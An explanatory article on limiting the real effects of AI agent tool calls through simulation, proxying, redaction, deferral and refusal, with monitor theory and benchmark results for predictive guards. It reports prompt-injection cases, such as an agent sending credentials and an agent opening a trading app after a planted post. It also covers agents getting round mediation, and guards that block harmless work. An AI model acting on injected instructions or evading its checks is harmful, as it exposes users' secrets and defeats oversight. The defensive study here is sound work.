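# Simulating, proxying, sanitising and deferring AI agent actions to limit their real effects

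## What lies between running an agent's action and refusing it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. A program around the model then carries out the request, for example by running a command, saving a file or sending an email. Any change the call makes outside the agent's own working text, such as a deleted record or a delivered message, is called a side effect.

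Agents make mistakes, and some of their actions have harmful side effects. The simplest safeguard is a check that either lets a call run or refuses it, and many safeguards work in much the same way. *AgentTrust* (2026), a system that inspects calls before they run, returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A call executes at once only on "allow" or "warn". Such verdicts determine whether a call runs, but leave many options for how it runs.

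Software can compute what a call would do without carrying it out (simulated execution, or a dry run). It can hand the call to a trusted intermediary that holds the credentials and carries out the request, perhaps in a narrower form (proxied execution). It can run the call and then redact or shorten the result before the agent sees it (sanitised execution). Or it can accept the call and hold back the effect until a check, a person or a time limit releases it (deferred execution). These execution modes intervene at different points between the agent and the world. Each gives up some useful result to remove some risk, and whether that trade is worthwhile depends heavily on the call.

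### One call, two paths

An agent works in a loop. The model proposes a call, software runs it, and the result enters the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. Results stay in the context, so a log file that the agent read at the start of a task can still affect what it does at the end.

Every call can change something in the world, along the effect path, and bring something back to the agent, along the information path. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a layer that mediates both paths. ARM checks each call before execution and forwards it to the tool only if every policy layer passes it; otherwise the agent gets an error. The tool's result returns through ARM, which records the data and where they came from before the agent receives them.

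A separate danger on the information path is prompt injection, in which someone writes text into the data an agent reads so that it acts as an instruction to the agent. A model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text in the same context, so it may follow instructions from the page instead of the user's. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, concludes that designers must treat the model as an "untrusted planner" whose proposals other software has to vet.

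### An outage, and the kinds of effect

Suppose a company's ordering service stops responding, and an engineer asks an agent to diagnose the outage. The agent has tools for reading logs, editing files, deleting database records and sending messages, and it makes four calls. First, it reads the recent logs, which show that the disk is full and also contain a secret key logged by mistake. It then edits a configuration file so that the service will keep less data, and deletes old records to free space. Finally, it messages the operations team to report the fault and the repair.

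Reading the logs changes nothing in the service, but it puts the key into the agent's context. Any later call can then leak it, most simply if the agent pastes part of the log into its message. Logs also record text that strangers supply, such as a name typed into an order form, so an attacker could plant a line telling maintenance agents to send the key to an outside address. A read can therefore cause harm by giving the agent information that it leaks or acts on in a later write.

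Reading and writing are hard to separate, because fetching a web page counts as a read but also sends an address, which may contain an access key, to someone else's server. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore puts its check on the action, whereas older designs put it between a user and a resource. An agent may then be allowed to read a customer's record but be blocked when it tries to forward the record or move money.

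Writes differ in whether a later action can undo or offset their effects. A reversible effect can be undone, as with a configuration edit if the old version survives. A compensable effect leaves something behind, but a second action can offset it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel reservation that the agent can cancel for a fee. An irreversible effect can be neither undone nor offset, and the paper's example is a confirmation email. The paper separately considers whether software can delay an effect before anyone outside sees it. Nobody can recall an email once it has gone, but a system that stages effects can hold it in a queue before sending it.

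The deletion in the outage example shows why a tool's name is a poor guide to its class. Deleting old records can be reversed with some hours' work if there is a recent backup, but is otherwise permanent. Even a reversible effect may do harm while it lasts, because other people and programs can act on the changed state before anyone restores the original.

### The seven modes compared

Redaction and output truncation change only the information the agent receives. Proxying mainly changes the action's real effects. Simulation, deferral and refusal have to change both, because a call that has not run has no real result, so the agent must receive something else in its place.

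| Execution mode | What reaches the world | What reaches the agent | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full execution | The whole effect | The whole result | All the harm the call can do, plus any secrets or prompt injection in the result |
| Simulation | Nothing, if the simulator is truly separate from the real system | A computed or predicted result | Wrong predictions, and plans that rest on them |
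| Proxying | Whatever the intermediary permits, perhaps less than the request | The real result, without the credentials | Mistakes inside the permitted scope; flaws in the intermediary |
| Redaction | The whole effect | The result minus chosen content | The effect itself; secrets that the filter misses; loss of facts the task needs |
| Output truncation | The whole effect | Part of the result, up to a limit | The effect itself; secrets inside the part that passes; missing evidence |
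| Deferral | Nothing until release, then the whole effect | A placeholder result, such as "queued" | A mistaken or late release; further work that assumes the effect has happened |
| Refusal | Nothing from this call | An error, or silence | An unfinished task; attempts by another route; whatever the error reveals |

If all of the agent's actions are executed, it may well repair the service in minutes. But the key is then in its context, and any records it mistook for old ones are actually lost.

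A simulated deletion shows how many records the call would remove and from which tables, so an engineer could catch a bad date range. The disk stays full, though, so simulation can help plan the repair but can't carry it out. Simulating the log read would be pointless, because invented logs are not evidence about the actual fault.

With proxying, an intermediary keeps the database password and might accept only one kind of request, such as deleting records older than a year from a single table. *SoK* recommends a related arrangement for secrets in general, in which software fetches a short-lived credential when the call is made and adds it only at execution, so that it never appears in the model's text. Neither arrangement removes a key that is already in the logs or prevents the loss of two-year-old records that the company still needs.

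Redaction deals with the key, because a filter masks it and keeps the lines about the full disk that the diagnosis needs. Output truncation is cruder. If the tool returns only the last two hundred lines, they may include the key and omit the first disk error. Limits also have other uses, and *SoK* proposes capping the size and rate of output to deter covert data leaks. Neither method helps with the deletion, because the records are gone before there is a result to edit.

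Deferral suits the deletion and the message. Both wait in a queue for the engineer to review, and the agent receives "queued" for each. The outage lasts at least as long as the wait. If the message goes out before the deletion runs, the team reads that the disk has free space while the deletion is still pending.

A system can refuse a call by returning an error or by dropping it silently. *Soteria* (2026), which checks an agent's plans, does both. When the model tries to skip a required check, Soteria blocks the call and returns an error that lists the available actions. In the run the paper reports, the model then corrects itself. Once the task has reached its final state, Soteria silently drops any further call. In the outage, refusing the deletion protects the records but leaves the service down. An error also gives the agent information, and *Causality Laundering* is about this leak through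 denials.

### Complete mediation

These modes work only if every relevant call passes through the enforcing layer, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. An agent with a command line can open the raw log file and read the key that the redacting tool masked, or send a message directly while the official one waits in its queue.

Designers of agent systems mostly assume that every call with an effect is mediated, or limit their claims to the calls that are. Mohammadi and colleagues list this assumption as one of three on which Atomix's guarantees depend. *Metis* (2026), a runtime for software agents, mediates "registered" effects, so someone still has to register them all. Schneider (2000) had already pointed out in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a rule against sending messages holds only if its author has found every way to send one, including ways deep in the system.

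Schneider also requires isolation, meaning that the program under control must not be able to alter the mechanism that controls it. The outage agent edits configuration files. If the layer's rules are stored in one of those files, the agent's edit can switch off the check on the deletion.

The layer also needs to observe calls that it will not stop. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates mediation (observing and evaluating at a given point) from enforcement (blocking or changing something there). A layer that observes only the message tool has no record that the agent has read a key, so it cannot treat the message any differently.

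### What a monitor can enforce

The theory of rules that depend on a run's history predates language-model agents. Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a policy. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if, whenever a run breaks it, every continuation of that run breaks it too.

One of his examples fits the outage closely. The policy forbids sending a message after reading a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. That second state has no permitted transition for a send, so an attempt to send ends the run. Applied to the four calls, this monitor lets the agent read the logs, change the configuration and delete the records, then halts it before it can send its message. This keeps the key from leaving by message, but it also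 leaves the team with an altered system and no explanation.

Such a monitor cannot enforce a finer rule, that the message must not depend on the key. Checking this requires knowing what the message would have been with a different key, and the monitor observes only the actual run. It has to enforce a stricter rule, which blocks some harmless runs. It also cannot enforce time limits, such as a policy that nobody may lose access to a resource for more than a set number of seconds. That policy is a safety property, but halting the program does not stop time from passing.

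*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) expands the role of monitors, letting them rewrite the stream of actions that a program attempts. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions, and an edit automaton can do all three. "Truncation" here means ending the run, unlike output truncation, which shortens a result and lets the run continue.

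How much the extra powers add depends on how enforcement is defined. Ligatti and colleagues require that a monitor's output always obey the policy and that a run that already obeys it keep its meaning. On the strict reading, the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before it considers the next. All four kinds of monitor then enforce exactly the safety properties, provided the program may attempt any sequence of actions.

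On a looser reading, the output need only be equivalent to the input, and the kinds of monitor then differ in what they can enforce. One that can only halt the run gains very little. One that suppresses actions can enforce a policy requiring an authenticated login, because it can drop an unauthenticated attempt that an authenticated login would have made redundant. One that inserts actions can enforce a rule that cable car passengers must show a ticket, because it can add that step and showing the ticket again does no harm. An edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs. It suppresses everything until the run so far obeys the policy, then inserts what it has withheld. In a market example, it holds back "take" until the matching "pay" arrives, then emits the two together.

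That is deferral, stated formally. The theorem makes it look like the strongest mode, but Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found a gap between the edit automata that people write for a policy and the ones that the theorem constructs. A larger problem for agents is that edit automata can always wait for the next action, but an agent that has asked for the logs cannot propose a sensible change until it has them. Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, raised this objection for ordinary programs, which often need a result before they can continue.

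*A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) describes the mandatory results automaton, a monitor that handles both a program's actions and their results. When the program attempts an action, the monitor may pass it to the system, pass on a different action, or return a result to the program without running anything. When the system returns a result, the monitor may give it to the program unchanged, alter it, or run another action first. In one example, a program requests a directory listing and the monitor removes a hidden file from the result. In another, a program tries to shut the machine down, and the monitor shows a confirmation window and proceeds only if the user agrees.

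Most of the table fits into these moves. Passing on a different action is proxying in a narrower form. Altering the result is redaction or output truncation. Answering without running anything covers simulation, refusal and replying "queued" when a message is deferred. The monitor can release that message during a later call. It cannot wait silently to see what the agent does next, as an edit automaton can, so deferral works only where the agent can continue with a placeholder. Ligatti illustrates an endless run with a program that asks for its mail, receives an empty result from the monitor and asks again, forever. An agent that tried to read a log and got "queued" back could plausibly do the same.

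Reddy showed that these automata enforce more than safety properties. The directory policy is an example. A run that stops just after the monitor receives the request violates the policy, because the monitor has not yet forwarded the request to the system. Forwarding it repairs the violation, so the policy is not a safety property.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to language-model agents and reaches a narrower result, because its policies cover only outgoing effects. A gate that must allow, block or replace each action before it takes irreversible effect can enforce only safety policies. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot retract a payment once sent, and blocking the payment would disrupt a run in which the confirmation was about to come. An edit automaton avoids this problem by holding the payment back.

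Ray's proof assumes that the gate can identify which actions break the policy. A spending cap can be checked by counting, but a rule against emailing personal data needs a classifier, which will sometimes be wrong. The classifier's error rate may also change once it starts blocking actions, because a blocked agent goes on to propose different ones. Tests on recordings of unblocked runs therefore may not predict how the gate performs in use, since an agent refused a deletion may try something that appears in none of those recordings.

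## Simulating an action before it runs

Simulation is one way for a gate to identify actions that break a policy. A person, the gate or the agent itself checks the simulated outcome before deciding whether to run the real call.

A simulation can also replace the real call, but then a write, such as the deletion in the outage, brings no real benefit. Developers can still use such simulations to test an agent before they rely on it. For getting work done, simulation only makes sense as a screen that lets calls run in full if their simulated results are acceptable and stops the rest. A perfect screen would keep every benefit and prevent every harm, and it would add one computation per call.

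Real screens miss some harmful calls and stop some harmless ones. Suppose a fraction p of an agent's calls would each do harm H, and the others would each bring benefit B. If the screen catches a fraction r of the harmful calls and wrongly stops a fraction f of the harmless ones, the remaining expected harm per call is p(1 − r)H, and the expected benefit lost per call is (1 − p)fB. Harmful calls are rare in most work, so even a screen with a low false-alarm rate can stop many more harmless calls than harmful ones.

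Predicting an action's effects is most useful when the call itself does not show the harm. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is setting up a Python project and changes the operating system's own Python version to get the code running. The change fixes an immediate problem, so a guard that judges actions by how they look at the time would probably allow it. It then breaks package managers and system services that depend on the old version, and recovery may require reinstalling the system. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the harm comes from several calls combined. An agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Together these calls publish a confidential document, although each looks routine on its own.

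### Previews built into the target system

Some systems can preview a change themselves. Terraform is HashiCorp's tool for managing cloud infrastructure from configuration files that describe which servers, databases and networks should exist. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that the "plan" command works out which changes would make the real resources match the files, without carrying them out. Terraform normally begins by checking whether anyone has changed the resources outside Terraform. A user can skip that check to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be based on an outdated record.

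The user can save a Terraform plan and apply it later, and Terraform then performs only the changes listed in it. Without a saved plan, the "apply" command generates a new one and asks for approval, as HashiCorp notes. When a person reviews an agent's work, only a saved plan guarantees that Terraform will attempt the same changes the reviewer read.

Kubernetes, which runs applications across a cluster of machines, can preview a change to the cluster through a server-side dry run. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the central server handles the request as usual, except that it doesn't save the resulting object. It fills in default values, validates the result, passes it through the admission controllers (programs that check or modify requests) and returns the final object. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, part of the documentation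 for an add-on to Kubernetes, recommends the method for checking a configuration and seeing its defaults. An agent could not easily work out those defaults from its own file, because some of them come from software installed in the cluster.

A preview can itself have side effects, because some admission controllers change things as they check a request. *KEP-576*, the Kubernetes design proposal for dry runs, lists several built-in controllers that might do this, including the one that enforces resource quotas. Under the proposal, developers adapt these controllers to dry runs, and developers of external controllers declare that theirs support the mode. If an external controller lacks this declaration, the server rejects the dry run with an error, which is better than a preview that changes something without the user's knowledge.

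Microsoft's command shell, PowerShell, has a similar option for single commands. When run with the WhatIf parameter, a command that supports it only prints a description of what it would do, such as which files it would delete. Each command's developer has to write the code that skips the real action when WhatIf is used. If a script's developer forgets to include this code for one step, that step may run for real.

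These previews use the real system, so they don't have to guess what it contains, but they show only what that system itself would do. A Kubernetes dry run returns the object the server would save, but it starts no program, so it cannot reveal that the new configuration would crash the service. A Terraform plan can list a database for replacement without showing which other teams use it.

The real state may also change between the preview and the action, a gap security engineers call "time of check to time of use". HashiCorp's hosted service solves part of this problem by discarding a saved plan if another run goes ahead first or Terraform's record of the resources changes in some other way, according to HashiCorp's *modes and options*. But people also change resources directly, as in HashiCorp's example of someone responding to an incident. Terraform's record doesn't reflect those changes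 until someone updates it using a separate mode, so an outdated plan can survive until then.

The deletion in the outage example has the same weakness. Suppose the preview lists 40,000 records more than a year old, and the engineer approves the deletion an hour later. If the approval covers the rule "older than a year", the deletion will also remove any records that passed the one-year mark during that hour. If it covers only the 40,000 listed records, no others will be deleted, but the deletion may still remove one that a colleague has reopened since the preview. A safer design stores a version number with each listed record and skips any record whose version has changed by the time the deletion runs.

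### Tools imitated by a language model

Many tools have no preview. In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues built ToolEmu, which replaces the tools with a language model. The model receives a tool's specification, the earlier calls and the new call, and generates a plausible output. The agent carries on as if the call had run, and another language model evaluates the whole run for dangerous actions. Developers could therefore test agents on tools that did not yet exist. The researchers assembled 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases, and even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of the cases, according to the automatic evaluation.

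Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be valid failures in the real world. That figure is about the failures it reported and gives no estimate of those it missed. For a test bench the error rate is tolerable, since a developer can read each report and discard the false ones. (An agent that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave differently there.)

This kind of emulation has a more basic flaw when it is used to screen live calls, because the emulator has no connection to the real system. Any count it gives of the records a deletion would remove is made up, and the engineer in the outage needs the actual count.

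### SafePred's loop

A world model predicts the state that would follow an action. It can start from the real current state and predict only what comes next, so less of the simulation is made up than in full emulation. It can also cover actions that the target system cannot preview. Chen and colleagues use a world model in SafePred, a guard for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

SafePred first turns written safety documents into a list of policies. A language model extracts the rules and merges duplicates, and the system adds a general policy that each action must serve the user's task. At each step, the agent then proposes an action. The world model, another prompted language model, receives this action, a text description of the screen, the task, the policies, the current plan and up to seven recent steps.

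SafePred makes two predictions in words. The short-term prediction covers what will change on the screen, and the long-term one covers how the action will affect the task, for example whether it creates an irreversible obstacle. SafePred does not simulate a chain of future screens, because Chen and colleagues consider such chains unreliable when an attacker or a change in the environment can intervene at any point.

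The world model then lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation and a suggestion, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts. In one case the agent was about to run a script with administrator rights, and the world model predicted that the agent would write a placeholder password into the command. After the warning, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to type the password.

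Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks with GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm covers harmful behaviour on a desktop computer, caused by prompt injection or the agent's own mistakes, and WASP covers prompt injection on websites. "Compliance" is the share of tasks in which a language model judged that the agent followed the safety policies. "Success" is the share of tasks the agent completed. The third measure counts only tasks that meet both conditions. The comparison includes a general safety prompt and HarmonyGuard, a guard that checks each output against policies and suggests corrections without predicting consequences.

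| Guard | OS-Harm: compliance / success / both (%) | WASP: compliance / success / both (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 / 22.0 / 22.0 | 54.8 / 63.1 / 51.2 |
| Safety prompt | 95.0 / 16.0 / 15.0 | 77.4 / 54.8 / 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 / 24.0 / 23.0 | 92.9 / 76.2 / 67.9 |
| SafePred | 99.0 / 35.0 / 34.0 | 97.6 / 97.6 / 96.4 |

SafePred scored best on every measure, and on WASP the improvement over no guard was very large. The agent also completed more tasks, which is unusual for a safeguard. But Chen and colleagues took the policies for each benchmark from the paper that introduced that benchmark, so the policies already described the kinds of harm in the test.

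There is much less evidence for long-term foresight. Chen and colleagues class 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risk. The agent complied in 41 of these (93.2%) with no guard and in all 44 with SafePred, which therefore corrected three. HarmonyGuard corrected none. Removing the long-term prediction from SafePred brought compliance back to about 93%, which suggests that the prediction helped in those three cases. With the safety prompt, the agent also complied in all 44 tasks but completed only one.

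Another test measured only how well each guard recognises unsafe actions, by having it label the steps of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right for 90.6% of steps and HarmonyGuard for 89.5%, but the agent's success rate on WASP tasks was 21.4 points higher with SafePred. Better recognition of unsafe actions can hardly explain such a large gap. More of it probably comes from the suggestions and revised plans that SafePred sends back to the agent.

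### What prediction costs, on computers and phones

On OS-Harm, SafePred raised average token use from about 133,000 to 248,000 and roughly tripled average latency. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to make the predictions. With this model, compliance was 94%, but success was only 23%, about the same as with no guard.

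DreamGuard predicts the result of an action as numbers rather than words. A fixed language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers. A small recurrent network uses these to update a compact summary of the run at every step, and predicts the summary that would follow the proposed action. From that prediction DreamGuard derives one score for immediate danger and another for risk that has built up over the run, then passes, holds or blocks the action. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using safe runs, to limit how many of them would trigger an alarm.

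DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds per call on average. When the same researchers ran SafePred, it took 7 to 19 seconds per call, depending on the benchmark. At those speeds, an agent that makes fifty calls would wait at least 350 seconds for SafePred and just over a second for DreamGuard. However, DreamGuard returns only a decision, without suggesting an alternative action to the agent or describing the predicted outcome for a reviewer.

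SafePred also did far worse at detecting danger in these tests than its own paper would suggest, flagging between 14.7% and 37.5% of unsafe runs across four benchmarks. However, the two sets of results measure different things. Lin and colleagues used recorded runs, in which a warning cannot lead the agent to a better action, while Chen and colleagues' compliance figures include tasks in which the agent would have behaved safely anyway. The low detection figures also come from a rival's re-run, which may not have used SafePred at its best.

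The team then tested the guards on a live GPT-5.1 agent with mock tools, in 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. With no guard, the agent had a safety rate of 18.75% on the unsafe cases and a utility rate of 94.23% on the harmless ones. SafePred raised safety to 41.67% but lowered utility to 67.31%, while DreamGuard raised safety to 72.92% with utility at 90.38%. TS-Guard, which Lin and colleagues class as reactive because it does not predict, had the same utility as DreamGuard and a safety rate of 66.67%, a difference of three cases.

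False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark of risks such as data leaks and stolen credentials, DreamGuard caught 77.2% of unsafe runs and interrupted 9.8% of safe ones. If one run in a hundred were unsafe, then in 1,000 runs it would catch about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and interrupt about 97 of the 990 safe ones, which is about twelve false alarms for each unsafe run caught. Operators might accept that for an agent that makes bank transfers, but probably not for one that edits drafts.

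*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction to agents that operate mobile phones, where one mistaken tap can buy something or delete data. It first screens the user's instruction, refusing openly malicious requests. At each later step, it uses the current screenshot and the proposed action to predict the next screen in words, then labels the action safe or unsafe with a brief reason. Describing the screen takes much less computation than generating an image of it, and safety rarely depends on the exact picture. If SeerGuard labels an action unsafe, it ends the task, whereas SafePred would ask the agent for another action.

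Most of the danger on phones seems to arise after the user gives the instruction. Of the 150 high-risk tasks Yu and colleagues examined, only 14 had a dangerous instruction, such as a request to send a death threat. In the other 136, the request looked harmless and the risk appeared on the screen. In one, the user asks the agent to check the latest post in a photo app, and the post contains an instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares. An agent guarded by the untrained base model opened the trading app. SeerGuard flagged that action as unsafe and refused it.

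The researchers combine their results into weighted scores. The risk-cost score is α × HC + (1 − α) × LR, where HC is the share of high-risk tasks that the agent completes and LR is the share of low-risk tasks that it refuses. With α at 0.8, which gives most of the weight to high-risk completions, SeerGuard reduced the score of a GPT-5.1 agent from 0.301 to 0.145. A matching safety-utility score rises when the agent refuses high-risk tasks and completes low-risk ones.

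These scores don't directly show how much useful work the guard prevents, but Yu and colleagues report them at several weights, so the underlying completion rates can be calculated. With SeerGuard, the GPT-5.1 agent's completion rate fell from about 37% to 13% on high-risk tasks and from about 92% to 65% on low-risk tasks. The agent therefore lost more than a quarter of the low-risk tasks it would otherwise have completed.

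SeerGuard also shows that predicting the next state and judging its risk are separate skills. Its model answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 70.2% for the base model it was built on and 83.2% for people. Another model built on the same base, but trained only to predict screens, scored 71.4%, slightly above the base model. Yet it was worse than the base model at detecting risky runs, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.594 against 0.667. SeerGuard's model, which also had safety training, reached 0.723.

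A verdict can be questionable even when the forecast behind it is correct. One example in SeerGuard's training data pairs a request to buy a white T-shirt with a click on the checkout button. It correctly predicts that the payment page will open, but the label is "unsafe" on the grounds that the payment is unauthorised, even though the user asked to buy the shirt. Whether a payment does harm depends on what the user has authorised, which a forecast of the next screen cannot establish.

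### Prediction as advice and as a binding check

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, investigated where the gains come from. They tested four acting models on HarnessAudit, a set of digital office workflows, and IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. Each model worked without prediction, with advisory prediction and with binding prediction. Under advisory prediction, the model could consult a world model and ignore its prediction. Under binding prediction, a guard checked every eligible action, blocked those it rated too risky, and checked each replacement in turn. The acting model normally served as its own world model, and the prediction method followed SafePred.

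On the digital tasks, safety adherence is a score from 0 to 100 that drops when an agent oversteps its limits on tools, resources or the flow of information. Task completion is also scored from 0 to 100, with credit for partial work. The household column in the table gives the percentage of runs that both finished the task and passed the safety checks. Each cell lists the results for no prediction, advisory prediction and binding prediction, in that order.

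| Acting model | Safety adherence, digital | Task completion, digital | Safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

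Binding prediction raised safety adherence for all four models on the digital tasks, but its effect on task completion varied. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety adherence rose 5.78 points while its task completion fell 4.66 points. Gemini's task completion barely changed. On the household tasks, Gemini achieved more safe successes and the other three models achieved fewer.

The binding check also raised average token use, from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens on the digital tasks (6.3 times as many) and by a factor of 3.15 on the household tasks. Each check sends the history and the policies to the world model again, and each blocked action starts another round of proposing and checking.

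Advice from a world model helped little, and two of the four models became less safe on the digital tasks when they could consult one. The models consulted it in 25% to 47% of digital runs. They nearly always changed their next action after consulting it, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%.

Several transcripts suggest that the models used forecasts as reassurance. In one, an agent consulted the world model before filing a formal compliance report because the filing could not be undone. The forecast put the risk at zero, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. The forecast would also have misled an engineer who relied on it.

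A binding check can fail if its risk estimates are inconsistent. In a household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the pour and recommended switching the strip off, but the simulated strip had no switch. The agent then proposed the pour again. The hazard had not changed, but this time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, partly on the grounds that pouring was the core of the task. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

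Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions without an agent. They gave seven models recordings of runs and asked them to judge the next action or a later one, up to the sixth action in the digital tasks and the third in the household ones. Recall, the share of risky actions that a model flags, matters more here than overall accuracy, which can mislead. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a model that flags nothing is right 90% of the time but has a recall of zero. For several models, recall dropped sharply beyond the first action, though not always smoothly, while accuracy stayed fairly steady.

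This is a serious weakness in a method whose main appeal is foresight, but the test is hard because judging the sixth action requires a model to predict what the agent will do in between as well as what would be dangerous. A guard that checks every action has another opportunity to catch the later action when the agent proposes it. Poor long-range recall therefore matters most when the current action already makes the later harm unavoidable, as with the change to the system's Python version.

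### Why a guard can work with a damaged prediction

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the binding check but deliberately corrupted its feedback in five ways. They removed the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text, garbled its key words, replaced it with filler of the same length, or reversed the whole prediction so that safe actions appeared risky and risky ones appeared safe.

When Qwen3.5-27B was the agent, irrelevant text raised safety adherence by 3.46 points and lowered task completion by 10.49 points compared with normal feedback. GLM-5.3-Flash also scored higher on safety and lower on completion when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or garbled. Gemini-3.7-Flash did worse on both measures in all three cases.

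The predictions still have value. In the four milder changes, the world model's judgment of whether the action was risky stayed intact and the agent lost only the reasons, so the check could still block the right actions. For two of the three models, then, the safety gains did not depend on the agent understanding why the guard had blocked an action. The reasons mattered more for finishing the task, since an agent told only that its action was unacceptable has to guess at a replacement.

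When the predictions were reversed, the check tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones, yet Qwen's safety adherence rose to 90.1 while its task completion fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety adherence and 4.7 for task completion. Most proposed actions are safe, so a reversed check blocks most of what an agent tries to do, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. Part of the benefit of any blocking guard may therefore come from the agent doing less, however accurate the guard's predictions are.

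The size of that part is unknown. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the guard with one that blocks actions at random equally often, which would be a fair test. Until someone does, a high safety score for a predictive guard means little without its completion score. The results also strengthen the case for cheaper guards. If most of the protection comes from the decision to block alone, a small classifier may protect nearly as well as a model that writes out what it predicts will happen, at six times the cost.

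Better forecasts alone may not close the gap either. Instead of using the world model's forecasts, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the outcome. Gemini's safety adherence rose from 72.2 with forecasts to 82.4 with these tests, and its task completion rose slightly. For Qwen and GLM, safety stayed about the same, and violations continued later in the runs. Even if a test accurately shows what one action will do, the agent can still choose an unsafe action later. In the outage, a correct preview of the deletion would not stop the agent from leaking the key in its message afterwards.

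## Letting a trusted intermediary carry out the action

An agent that holds a database password can run any command the password allows, even if its last command was previewed. In proxied execution, a trusted intermediary holds the password instead and carries out the agent's commands. A deletion still happens and frees disk space, but only within limits that the agent cannot change.

### Why the agent should not hold the credential

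A credential is a secret, such as a password or access token, that a service accepts as proof of authority. Anyone with a copy can usually use it from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Defences in the model gave little protection because they work by detecting departures from what the user wants, and this instruction came from the user. A credential that never enters the agent's environment cannot leak from it, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model itself.

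Credentials also tend to allow more than the task requires. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to summarise the issues in one engineering project but has a credential that can read many. The service accepts a read of any of them. Narrower tokens help if the issuing system has information about the task and every service enforces the limits, but often the agent gets the broad credential.

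Moving the credential to an intermediary solves only the first of these problems. The agent cannot take the password elsewhere, but if the intermediary forwards every request, the agent can still delete every record. Some designs therefore limit the credential's use to particular operations. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of an operation and a custodian uses the credential only for the operation that matches. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) applies custody to resources that an agent obtains during its work. The agent receives a handle that it cannot export and can use only through a broker.

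### One deletion, step by step

Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda describe a boundary that handles both custody and narrowing. Suppose the outage agent asks its database tool to delete all 40,000 records more than a year old.

The platform first attaches the agent's registered identity to the call, outside the arguments that the agent writes. An agent that could state its own identity could claim one with wider permissions. A component called a connector then translates the call into a typed form with separate entries for the actor, the operation and the resource, which here would be the outage agent, "delete" and the order-history table.

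The boundary checks this typed call against two policies. The data owner writes the first, which sets the most that any agent may do, and the second can narrow that for a particular agent. Every call is denied by default, but the owner's policy can make it eligible to run. Either policy can then deny it or hold it for an outside decision.

Next, the boundary narrows the arguments. If the owner allows deletions of up to 10,000 rows from this one table, and the agent's own policy allows 5,000, the limit is the smallest number that applies:

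min(40,000, 10,000, 5,000) = 5,000 rows

The software applies the lowest limit, so raising the agent's limit to 50,000 would not let it exceed the owner's limit of 10,000. The order in which the software finds the rules doesn't matter either. Millstone and colleagues prove both properties for their model, under stated conditions. The boundary uses the real credential to send the request only after narrowing it. It logs the decision, and the database's reply returns through the same boundary.

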